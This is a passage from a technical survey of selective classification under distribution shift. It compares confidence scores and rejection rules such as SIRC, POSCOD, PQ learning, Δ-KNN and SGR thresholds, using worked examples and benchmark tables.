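Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same, so the classifier's error probability at x is r(x) wherever x came from. Foreign inputs then need no extra penalty, and the system should answer whenever r(x) is at most t, which means answering B as well as A. Xia and Bouganis treat covariate shift as a different problem because they define foreign inputs as ones whose true label is outside the classifier's classes. They cite Kamath and colleagues' work on question answering as an example of covariate shift.

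If the developer knew r(x) exactly, an input's origin would be irrelevant under covariate shift. Origin matters in practice because the estimate of r(x) is worse where source data are sparse. Suppose the true error rate for a certain kind of input is 30%. If a calibrator is fitted to 400 such inputs, about 120 of them will be errors. If it is fitted to only four, there will be no errors about a quarter of the time, and the calibrator could rate these inputs as safe. An outlier score is therefore a useful warning that the error estimate may be wrong, but it is not in itself a reason to refuse.

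### SIRC: adjusting softmax response with a feature score

The simplest estimate of r(x) is 1 minus the softmax response. The density ratio is harder to estimate, especially without foreign examples. Xia and Bouganis use a second score computed from the network's last hidden features. One version is the total size of the features, and another measures how close they are to the directions in which source features usually vary. Both tend to be lower for foreign images.

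If s₁ is the softmax response and s₂ the feature score, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on source data, the combined confidence is

SIRC = −(1 − s₁) · (1 + exp(−3 − (s₂ − μ)/σ))

The second factor is 1.05 for an image with an average feature score, so the image ranks almost as it would by softmax response alone. The factor rises to 2 when the feature score is three standard deviations below average, and to 8.4 when it is five below. An image with a softmax response of 0.95 and a feature score five standard deviations below average therefore ranks the same as an image with a softmax response of 0.60 and an average feature score.

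Because SIRC multiplies the two parts, the feature score has little effect when the classifier's confidence is very high. An image with the same strange features and a softmax response of 0.999 still ranks above an average-looking image at 0.99. The optimal rule adds the two parts, so high confidence can't cancel a large density ratio.

Xia and Bouganis trained networks on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, and mixed the test images with nine foreign datasets. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images. The table shows the percentage of misclassified and foreign images that each score accepted, averaged over five networks, so lower is better. ViM adds the residual score to energy, which combines all the network's raw outputs.

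| Score | Misclassified source images accepted | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 52.13 | 43.25 |
| Entropy | 54.05 | 38.24 |
| SIRC, softmax response and residual | 52.10 | 34.98 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.01 | 30.05 |
| Energy | 69.79 | 35.32 |
| ViM | 78.13 | 38.14 |
| Residual alone | 96.45 | 78.97 |

Energy and ViM, which were designed as outlier detectors, let through fewer foreign images than softmax response but many more of the network's mistakes. Xia and Bouganis explain that the usual tests for outlier detection count misclassified source images as ones to accept, so a detector can score better by accepting more of these images.

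SIRC's gains depended heavily on the type of foreign image. On randomly generated noise, SIRC with entropy and residual let through 4.9% of images, compared with 56.8% for softmax response. On photographs from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 in training, it let through 58.9%, compared with 59.7% for softmax response. Softmax response was the best choice when most of the penalty came from errors on source images.

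### Putting estimates into the optimal rule

Narasimhan and colleagues instead estimate r(x) and the density ratio and put both into the optimal formula, a method known as a plugin estimator. They prove that the resulting rule's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most four times the average error in the estimates of the class probabilities and of the chance that an input is from the source.

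Their source-only version uses softmax response for r(x) and one of Xia and Bouganis's feature scores in place of the density ratio. On ImageNet, the version with the residual score had the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve on five of eight foreign datasets. The version with feature size was worse than softmax response on all eight. With photographs of celebrities as the foreign data, for example, the area was 0.145 for the residual version, 0.241 for softmax response and 0.337 for the feature-size version. SIRC with the same feature size scored 0.248, only slightly worse than softmax response despite the poor outlier score.

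The alternative is to learn the ratio from data. Narasimhan and colleagues use unlabelled inputs collected during deployment, which contain both source and foreign images. They train a second output of the network to tell this pool from the source data. From that output they can calculate u(x), the density of the unlabelled pool divided by the density of source data. If a share ρ of the pool is really source data, then

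u(x) = ρ + (1 − ρ) · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

With ρ = 0.1 and u(x) = 0.55, the ratio is (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5. To find ρ, the developer averages u(x) over images that could not be foreign, because the ratio is zero for those images and u(x) therefore equals ρ. Narasimhan and colleagues used a random sample of source images, which works only if foreign images rarely look like source images. If every foreign image fell among the source images, the average would be 1 whatever the value of ρ.

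The networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on equal numbers of source and foreign images. Answering on a foreign image counted as three times as bad as an error on a source image. The table gives the area under the resulting curve; lower is better. The source-only rule uses the residual score. The rules in the last three columns learned the ratio from an unlabelled pool whose foreign images came from the named dataset.

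| Foreign test images | Softmax response | Source-only rule | Random Images | OpenImages | Same dataset as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| LSUN | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.267 | 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
| Texture | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.218 |
| Average | 0.340 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.212 |

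On average, training on one kind of foreign image helped with another, but only slightly more than using no foreign images. Results also varied widely between test sets. Training on OpenImages nearly halved the area on Places but made the rule worse than plain softmax response on SVHN's house numbers. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that the rule misjudges the density ratio when the foreign images in testing differ from those in training.

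The pools in the last column contained only 10% foreign images, while those in the other two contained 90%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching data. This difference may be why OpenImages did better than matching images on Places.

### POSCOD and the corrected sigmoid

A developer rarely knows how common foreign inputs will be. Franc and colleagues avoid the question by changing the aim. Their system must accept at least a chosen share c of source inputs, and within that limit it minimises

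(1 − α) · (selective risk on source inputs) + α · (share of foreign inputs accepted)

The best rule still adds r(x) to the weighted density ratio, but the weight is now αc/(1 − α), which the developer can calculate in advance. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the weight is 0.9. The rule is optimal for any fixed classifier, although inputs exactly on the threshold may have to be accepted or rejected at random.

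Their method, POSCOD, also learns the density ratio from source data and an unlabelled mixture. An ordinary sigmoid is the wrong shape for this task. Suppose the two pools are equally large and half of the unlabelled pool is source data. An ordinary source image is then twice as likely to come from the source pool as from the unlabelled one, so the probability of the source pool can never exceed 2/3. A standard sigmoid can rise all the way to 1. POSCOD replaces it with

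P(source pool | x) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(v(x)))

where v(x) is a weighted sum of the network's features. The fit determines a as well as the weights. In this example a should be 0.5, which gives the maximum of 2/3, and the developer can work back from a to the share of foreign images in the pool.

This formula is exact if the features of source and foreign inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. The share of foreign images is identifiable only if the foreign distribution contains no source data.

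The table shows results for a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each figure is the quantity being minimised (in per cent, with α = 0.5), averaged over all acceptance rates for source images.

| Foreign images | Softmax response | Density ratio alone | SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.47 | 14.25 | 14.27 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 16.67 | 12.67 | 7.44 |
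| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 12.70 | 8.02 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 13.19 | 10.50 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 15.65 | 9.75 | 6.48 |

The sum did far better than either part. Replacing the corrected sigmoid with a standard one made POSCOD worse on all five datasets. On NINCO, for example, the figure rose from 7.44 to 8.83.

The comparison with SIRC is weaker evidence about addition versus multiplication than it seems. In another test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from foreign images with no source images mixed in. SIRC with its default settings scored 13.24 on SSB-Hard, and the sum scored 6.10. When they tuned both methods on the test data, SIRC reached 6.59 and the sum 5.88, and SIRC was marginally ahead on NINCO. Most of the original gap on these two datasets therefore came from SIRC's default settings. On Textures, a clear gap remained after tuning, with SIRC at 7.45 and the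 sum at 4.23.

Franc and colleagues also report that the sum beat SIRC on every source dataset, but their results include an exception. With CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, POSCOD scored 13.13 and SIRC with the same ratio scored 12.36.

More importantly for a developer, POSCOD's foreign training images came from the same dataset as its foreign test images. These results therefore show how well the rule works when the developer has a sample of the kind of foreign inputs it will face, but not how it would handle a new kind.

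### What source data alone cannot guarantee

Franc and colleagues also prove a limit on learning SCOD from source data alone. Suppose a family of selective classifiers has at least two members with different selection functions, and an algorithm picks a member of the family after seeing only labelled source examples. However many examples it receives, the algorithm cannot guarantee a nearly optimal choice for every possible source distribution and every possible foreign distribution. A nearly optimal choice means that, with high probability, the cost is close to the minimum and the share of accepted source inputs is close to the required one. The proof builds on a similar theorem about outlier detection by Fang and colleagues.

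Inputs A and B show why. Both have an error probability of 0.05, and they differ only in the density of foreign inputs. The same input could be like A in one deployment and like B in another. The source data would be identical in both, so an algorithm that uses only source data would have no basis for answering in one and refusing in the other.

A source-only rejector can still do well on a particular foreign dataset without contradicting the theorem. SIRC and the source-only plugin rule often did well because their assumption, that foreign images produce unusual features, was often true. But a developer can't confirm such an assumption from source data.

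### PQ learning and unlabelled test inputs

PQ learning gives the algorithm unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, Q, which allows guarantees under arbitrary shifts from the training distribution, P. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, trace the idea to Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), whose algorithm, Rejectron, achieves low rates of both refusals on inputs from P and wrong answers on inputs from Q.

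Suppose a classifier has to find the cut-off between low and high values. Every labelled example below 3 is "low", every one above 5 is "high", and there are none in between. Cut-offs of 3.1 and 4.9 fit these data equally well. If the test inputs include many values near 4, the algorithm can detect without their labels that the two cut-offs classify them differently. It abstains on those inputs but still classifies 2 and 7.

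El-Yaniv and Wiener's method is similar, but it requires every candidate to agree, so it can refuse almost everything. Because PQ learning allows a small error rate, it can compare its main classifier with just a few others, which Goel and colleagues call validators. Each validator fits the labelled data, so it should rarely disagree with the main classifier on new source inputs. If 20 validators each disagree with it on 0.1% of source inputs, the system refuses at most 2% of them.

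Goel and colleagues show why a few validators can be enough. Suppose 21 candidates are drawn at random from the same pool, and one is called the challenger and the other 20 the validators. For any test input, the chance that only the challenger disagrees with the main classifier is at most 1/21, since each of the 21 is equally likely to be the only one that disagrees. An argument from game theory extends this bound to every candidate, including the correct one, if the algorithm chooses its validators at random in a suitable way. So the system rarely answers when the correct candidate disagrees with the main classifier.

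Goel and colleagues extend the method to systems that take a series of actions, such as a self-driving car that can pull over. For fixed policies, the data required grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted rate of failure, so halving ε takes about four times as much data. If the expert being imitated sometimes acts at random, even a single decision requires at least on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples.

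These guarantees set no minimum coverage on the test distribution, so a system that refuses every test input can still satisfy them. Goel and colleagues also count errors as a share of all test inputs, so an error rate of 1% could mean that the system answers 10% of the inputs and gets a tenth of those wrong.

PQ learning doesn't contradict the negative result of Franc and colleagues, because their theorem applies to algorithms that see only source data. PQ learning also assumes that every test input has a correct answer, that the same rule determines it in both distributions, and that the algorithm's set of candidates includes that rule. The algorithm only has to avoid errors and avoid refusing source inputs unnecessarily, not find the best trade-off between the two. In SCOD, a foreign input has no correct answer, so the PQ guarantee doesn't rule out the main classifier and all its validators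 agreeing that a photograph of a dog shows a 7.

### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh divide inputs, whether source or foreign, into those that the classifier gets right, with density p_c(x), and those that it gets wrong, with density p_w(x). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule is to answer when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold. Among all rules that refuse the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones.

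Given the classifier's overall accuracy, the ratio determines the probability of a correct answer. If the classifier is right on 80% of all inputs, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 before looking at x. A ratio of 2 raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Ranking by the ratio is therefore equivalent to ranking by error probability over the whole mixture, as Chow's rule requires. This ranking covers both covariate shift and inputs with no correct answer, but the developer must still estimate the two densities on inputs that may be unlike the training data.

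Heng and Soh estimate them from labelled source examples, which they sort by whether the classifier gets them right. Their score Δ-KNN compares how close a new input is to its nearest neighbours in each group:

Δ-KNN = (average log distance to the nearest wrong examples) − (average log distance to the nearest right ones)

The distances are measured between the network's features, usually to the 25 nearest examples in each group. A second score, Δ-MDS, uses normal distributions fitted to the two groups instead. Both scores differ from an outlier detector, which measures only how far an input is from the training data. If an input is 0.1 from the correctly classified examples and 0.2 from the misclassified ones, its Δ-KNN score is log 2, or 0.69. An input at distances of 0.7 and 1.4 has the same score, although it is seven times as far from both groups.

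The score also includes a multiple of the gap between the two largest logits, so it combines distances with the classifier's outputs. The proof that this sum is optimal assumes that the true densities have a matching product form, so the main evidence for the sum is experimental.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, for two models. CLIP matches images to written descriptions of the classes, and EVA is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The tests use ImageNet images, either alone or mixed with sketches of the same classes or with badly corrupted photographs.

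| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, with sketches | CLIP, with corrupted | EVA, ImageNet | EVA, with sketches | EVA, with corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 9.08 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 3.32 | 8.15 | 6.41 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 10.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 4.00 | 7.15 | 6.77 |
| SIRC | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 3.68 | 8.71 | 6.84 |
| Logit gap | 4.83 | 6.84 | 12.6 | 2.33 | 5.90 | 5.50 |
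| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 7.55 | 12.1 | 2.60 | 5.91 | 5.74 |
| Δ-KNN and logit gap | 3.98 | 6.13 | 11.3 | 2.31 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Δ-MDS and logit gap | 4.13 | 6.27 | 11.1 | 2.26 | 5.45 | 5.12 |

The combined scores were the best in every column, but most of the improvement over softmax response came from the logit gap, which needs no fitting. With CLIP and sketches, switching to the logit gap reduced the area from 12.3 to 6.84, and adding Δ-KNN reduced it to 6.13. SIRC did worse than softmax response throughout, even on ordinary ImageNet images, so covariate shift can't be the only reason.

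The learned scores helped CLIP more than EVA. Heng and Soh attribute differences between the models to the shape of their features. Another possible reason is that EVA had trained on the examples used to fit the scores. CLIP classified the images without training on ImageNet's labels, so those examples were close to held-out data for it.

The paper recommends EVA over CLIP based on average areas of 3.86 for EVA and 5.01 for CLIP, but CLIP's average includes three datasets on which EVA wasn't tested. On the four datasets they share, CLIP's average is 6.43, so the recommendation still holds and EVA's advantage is larger.

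The gains were much smaller for text. When a language model predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews under covariate shift, softmax response had an area of 13.9. The best combination, Δ-MDS with softmax response, reduced it to 13.6.

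## Thresholds and rejection on unseen shifts

A score such as Δ-KNN only ranks inputs, so a system also needs a threshold to decide which ones to answer. Developers normally set this threshold on held-out source data. When the inputs change, a rejector can fail in two ways. Its score may rank inputs less well, or it may rank them as well as before while the old threshold gives the wrong coverage or error rate.

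### Bad rankings and misplaced thresholds

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 answers 800 of 1,000 source images and gets 40 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. A new camera then produces harder images, and the classifier would be right on only 700 of 1,000. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| | Ranking still good | Ranking lost |
|---|---|---|
| Images answered at a threshold of 0.7 | 900 | 900 |
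| Errors | 210 (23%) | 270 (30%) |
| Images answered at a threshold of 0.9 | 650 | 650 |
| Errors | 33 (5%) | 195 (30%) |

If the ranking is still good, raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the error rate back to 5%. If errors are equally common at every level of confidence, no threshold helps, and the developer needs a better score or a better classifier.

A risk-coverage curve measures only how well a system's confidences rank its answers. The curve covers every possible threshold, so raising all the confidences without changing their order has no effect on it. A system can therefore have a good curve and still answer far too many inputs once its threshold is fixed. Most of the results described so far, including Kamath and colleagues' coverage at 80% accuracy, have this limitation.

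### Setting a threshold for coverage

Thresholds can be wrong even without a shift. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this on CIFAR-10 with a SelectiveNet that answered when its selection value exceeded 0.5, and with an ordinary network whose softmax threshold they set on its training images. The table gives the percentage of test images each system answered.

| Target coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
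|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| 75% | 64.2 | 80.2 |
| 80% | 68.0 | 82.6 |
| 85% | 72.1 | 85.3 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| 95% | 82.3 | 91.0 |

Softmax response missed its targets by 12 points on average, always by answering too little. This is probably because the network was more confident on images it had trained on, so a threshold that suited those images was too high for new ones. SelectiveNet missed by 3.6 points on average, answering too much at low targets and too little at high ones.

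The remedy is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out images, such as the 30th for a target coverage of 70%. This needs no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

The coverage on new images will still differ a little from the target, because the held-out images are a random sample. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Geifman and El-Yaniv show that with probability at least 1 − δ the difference is at most

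ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of held-out images. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 4.3 percentage points. It falls to 1.4 points with 10,000 images, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 18,400. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold fixed in advance, whereas this one comes from the same images. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Rabanser and Papernot recommend for this purpose, covers all thresholds at once and gives the same formula.

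The usual error is smaller than this worst-case margin. Rabanser and Papernot note that it is on the order of √(c(1 − c)/n) for a target coverage c and n images. With a target of 70% and 1,000 images, this is about 1.4 percentage points.

Pugnana and colleagues found in their benchmark that this kind of calibration worked well on data from the same source. On datasets with more than two classes, four methods never fell more than 2 points short of their target coverage, and shortfalls above 10 points were rare for any method. On two-class datasets, the methods reached the full target in 40% to 57% of tests, which is roughly as expected because an unbiased threshold falls slightly short about half the time.

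### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

A developer who wants to limit the error rate rather than the coverage needs labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm for this in 2017, called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). It takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate and a permitted chance of failure δ. It then searches for the lowest threshold that it can show to be safe:

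1. Run the classifier on m labelled examples that it didn't train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps.

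The upper bound comes from Gascuel and Caraux (1992). If the classifier makes e errors on n accepted examples, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors when the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than the solution, so few errors would be even less likely. Dividing δ by k accounts for testing k thresholds, each of which could pass by luck.

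Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples, wants an error rate of at most 5% and accepts a 5% chance of failure. The search takes ten steps, so each step is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure. The first four steps might go as follows, with invented error counts.

| Examples accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | accept more |
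| 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | accept more |
| 875 | 39 | 4.5% | 6.6% | accept fewer |
| 812 | 28 | 3.4% | 5.5% | accept fewer |

The remaining steps search between 750 and 812 accepted examples. The classifier's observed error rate was below 5% even with 875 examples accepted, but that could easily have been luck. The guarantee therefore reduces coverage somewhat, but by less as the developer labels more examples.

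Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with softmax response and δ = 0.001. They set the threshold on about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-100 and about 25,000 for ImageNet, then tested it on a similar number of other images. The table gives the coverage and error rate on the test images.

| Target error rate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.3% coverage, 1.9% error | 25.9% coverage, 1.6% error |
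| 5% | 44.5% coverage, 4.1% error | 48.8% coverage, 4.7% error |
| 10% | 59.5% coverage, 9.4% error | 65.0% coverage, 9.9% error |
| 20% | 77.8% coverage, 18.1% error | 86.8% coverage, 19.6% error |

Test error never exceeded the bound in the SGR experiments, but the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. With a 2% target on CIFAR-10, SGR accepted about 4,240 of 5,000 images, made about 68 errors on them and reported a bound of 1.99%. With δ = 0.001 and 13 search steps, the formula gives about 2.5%. If the true error rate were 1.99%, the classifier would make 68 or fewer errors about 4% of the time, far more often than the 0.1% that δ allows. The algorithm is sound as a design, but these results don't demonstrate control at 99.9% confidence.

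Pugnana and colleagues applied SGR to 16 methods and found it less reliable at strict targets. They set each target as a fraction of the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. When the target was one tenth of that rate, the average error of an ensemble of networks was about a third of the target, but the REG calibrator's was about three times the target. REG's coverage was also about 40 points below the best method's.

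These failures occurred without any shift. One possible cause is that SGR always returns a threshold, even if none meets the target. If every bound is too high, the search keeps raising the threshold until only one or two examples pass, and the bound is then close to 100%. That bound is still valid but useless, so a developer has to check the returned bound before relying on the threshold.

### The same threshold in three mixtures

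Both guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. If the distribution shifts, a larger held-out set doesn't restore them. With a million held-out images, the Hoeffding margin shrinks to 0.14 points, but it still applies only to coverage on source images.

A threshold can fail even if the classifier and the score work as they did before on each kind of input. Suppose a system answers 80% of source inputs and gets 95% of those right, and answers 40% of foreign inputs and gets 60% of those right. In the table, only the share of source inputs varies.

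| Source share of inputs | Coverage | Right answers, as a share of all inputs | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 70.8% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 50.0% | 83% |
| 10% | 44% | 29.2% | 66% |

In the first row, for example, when 90% of inputs come from the source, the system answers 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of inputs. A developer who tested it on that mix would report 93% accuracy. If the application requires at least 90% accuracy, the system meets that requirement only while at least 75% of inputs come from the source.

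The fall in coverage from 76% to 44% is a useful warning because a developer can see it without labels. But stable coverage doesn't prove that the system is safe. If the system answered 80% of foreign inputs and only 20% of those answers were right, coverage would stay at 80% for any mix of source and foreign inputs. With equal numbers of each, accuracy on answered inputs would be 57.5%.

Restoring the old coverage can also lower accuracy. With equal shares, the system in the table answers 60% of inputs. To get back to 80%, the developer would have to lower the threshold so that the system accepts inputs it had refused, three quarters of which are foreign. If half of the extra answers were right, accuracy would fall from 83% to 75%.

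### Eighteen methods on source data

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 selective classification methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. The methods include SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training and the calibrators ConfidNet, REG and SELE. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

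Each method's error rate was measured relative to that of always predicting the most common class on the same accepted inputs. A value of 0.4 means the method made 40% as many errors. The table shows how this figure changed as coverage fell from 99% to 70%, for the two best and two worst methods on each type of dataset.

| Method | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average softmax response | 0.485 → 0.365 | 0.182 → 0.117 |
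| Softmax response, one network | 0.488 → 0.363 | 0.197 → 0.127 |
| REG | 0.544 → 0.529 | 0.256 → 0.256 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 → 0.564 | – |
| SELE | – | 0.252 → 0.217 |

The ensemble averages the softmax responses of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. It had the best average rank at every coverage, but a plain network with softmax response came close. At each coverage, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that claims that a particular method is superior deserve caution.

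In their statistical tests, SelectiveNet with its own selection head, Deep Gamblers, ConfidNet, REG and SELE were all significantly worse than the best methods at one or more coverage levels, but plain softmax response never was. This supports Feng and colleagues' advice to discard learned selectors, on a much wider range of datasets than they used. Fitting the selector separately doesn't by itself solve the problem, since REG gained nothing from abstaining on the datasets with more than two classes.

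The benchmark's evidence is limited because Pugnana and colleagues trained each network once and resampled only the test set, so their comparisons ignore variation between training runs. They also used a single architecture per dataset. The ensemble has a small lead but needs about ten times as much training as one network. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, avoids this extra training by combining the predictions of one network saved at several points during a single training run.

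### Which inputs the systems refuse

Pugnana and colleagues found that most of the methods refused the rarer class far more often than the common one on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. They divided the rarer class's share of the accepted inputs by its share of all inputs, so a value of 1 means that the method refused both classes equally often. For SelectiveNet, the value fell from 0.95 at 99% coverage to 0.375 at 70%. At 70% coverage, the value was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods.

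If SelectiveNet's average held for 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them from eventual defaulters, the system would answer 700. These would include about 26% of the defaulters' applications and 75% of the others. A low error rate on the answered applications would be weak evidence of how well the system recognises defaulters.

This imbalance also makes coverage sensitive to the mix of classes. If the share of defaulters rose from 10% to 30% and the acceptance rate for each class stayed the same, coverage would fall from 70% to about 60%.

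Two methods, AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC, avoided the problem. Both are designed for two-class datasets with a rare class, and refuse inputs whose score for that class lies between two estimated bounds. Their ratios stayed close to 1 at every coverage. Pugnana and colleagues warn that the imbalance in the other methods could also affect the people who review refused cases. For example, a loan officer who receives mostly bad applications may come to treat a refusal by the system as evidence against the applicant.

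### Images made of random pixels

For the 20 image datasets, Pugnana and colleagues also tested 16 methods on images with random pixel values, keeping the thresholds set on source images. The random images contain nothing to classify, so a system should refuse all of them.

No method rejected the noise images on every dataset. An ensemble that ranked inputs by the entropy of its predictions did best, but it accepted an average of 46% of the noise images when its threshold was set for 99% coverage of the source data, and 15% when it was set for 70%. The ensemble with average softmax response accepted 70% and 22% at the same coverage levels.

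The results varied widely with the source data. Networks trained on SVHN's house numbers rejected almost all of the noise at the five lowest target coverages. With networks trained on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of cells, most methods accepted nearly all of the noise, and only REG and the entropy-based ensemble rejected all of it. REG was among the worst methods at avoiding errors on source images, so rejecting noise well does not show that a method is a good rejector overall.

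Networks represent random images similarly, which may explain why a system tends to accept almost all of them or almost none. If the images get nearly the same features, their scores are also nearly the same, and whether those scores are above the threshold depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. An average acceptance rate of 15% could then mean that the system accepts almost all noise images on about three datasets and almost none on the rest.

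A rejector that rejects random noise may still accept realistic images from outside its training distribution. Failing this extreme test is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that the method can accept inputs that have nothing in common with its training data.

The benchmark compares selection heads with calibrators, but all 18 methods learned only from source data. It therefore omits the kind of calibrator that Kamath and colleagues recommend, which also learns from known out-of-distribution examples. The results show how source-only rejectors fail, but not whether training on one kind of out-of-distribution input helps with another.

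### The gap to a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot try to explain why real systems fall short of the best possible ranking. They define the gap at each coverage as the difference between the system's accuracy and the limit described earlier, which assumes the system accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones.

Better ranking can close only part of the gap. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on half of its inputs and a 55% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. At 50% coverage, the limit is 100%, but a system with these exact probabilities available would accept the safer half and be right 95% of the time. If a fifth of the inputs a real system accepts come from the riskier half, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%. Of its 13-point gap to the limit, 8 points come from bad ranking, and 5 would remain even if it had the exact probabilities.

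Rabanser and Papernot list five sources for the whole gap:

| Source of the gap | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input doesn't determine the correct label | Collect repeated labels |
| Approximation error | The classifier is worse than the best possible one | Use a more capable model |
| Ranking error | The system accepts riskier inputs and refuses safer ones | Use a score that draws on more information |
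| Sampling error | The estimate comes from a limited number of examples | Use more held-out data |
| Optimisation error and shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or the inputs change | Improve training, or adapt to the new inputs |

Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these terms, but the two-class version is wrong as written. It measures approximation error as the difference between the chance that the classifier is right and the chance that the label is 1. This difference is always zero when the classifier answers 1, even if that answer is usually wrong. Suppose the label is 1 only 10% of the time and the classifier always answers 1. At 10% coverage its gap is 90 points, yet the label noise is 10 points and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero.

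Comparing the classifier with the more likely label fixes the formula. But label noise and approximation error then add up to the selective error rate, which is always at least as large as the gap. The bound therefore holds without the ranking term, and the five terms are better read as a checklist than as a breakdown of the gap.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the gap in place

Ranking error is the only part of the gap that a new confidence score can reduce. Temperature scaling can change how inputs are ranked when there are three or more classes, but Rabanser and Papernot argue that this is rare because it requires particular patterns in the logits of the classes the model did not predict.

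They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. They also advise against histogram binning, which replaces all the confidences in a range with a single value. This can improve calibration, but the system can no longer rank inputs within that range.

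In another experiment, they tested whether a network's internal features contain information about its errors that its confidence score misses. They trained the network on 80% of the training images, then used the other 20% to train a small calibrator, of the kind described earlier, to predict the network's errors from those features. If the calibrator predicts errors better than the network's confidence does, a learned score can still help.

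On CIFAR-10, the calibrator's advantage hardly changed as the main network trained. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for plain softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but not for Self-Adaptive Training or the ensemble. It grew even more on Stanford Cars, where the calibrator added little to the ensemble's confidence but more to that of the other methods. These results suggest that calibrators help more on tasks with many classes. However, the published curves show only the change since the first epoch, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the calibrator had no advantage. The measure also improves with better calibration, not just better ranking.

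### How accuracy changes the gap

The gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a score carries no information about errors, a classifier with overall accuracy a has accuracy a at every coverage, and the area between its curve and the limit is −a · ln a. This area is 0.05 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 70%. A less accurate classifier therefore tends to have a larger gap even if its score is no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

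This matters for Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that the larger of two Gemma 3 language models had a smaller gap, as larger image classifiers did. They compared the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns below compare their figures with the area for an uninformative score at the same accuracy.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Area of the gap | Area with an uninformative score | Ratio |
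|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12 billion, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4 billion, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12 billion, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The ratio barely changes. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but its confidence was no better than the smaller model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its higher accuracy alone would produce about as small a gap.

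### Corrupted images and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot then measured the gap under shift on CIFAR-10-C, pooling 15 kinds of corruption at each severity level, and on the new hospital in Camelyon17. They also trained classifiers on an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, then stretched, rotated or moved the test points.

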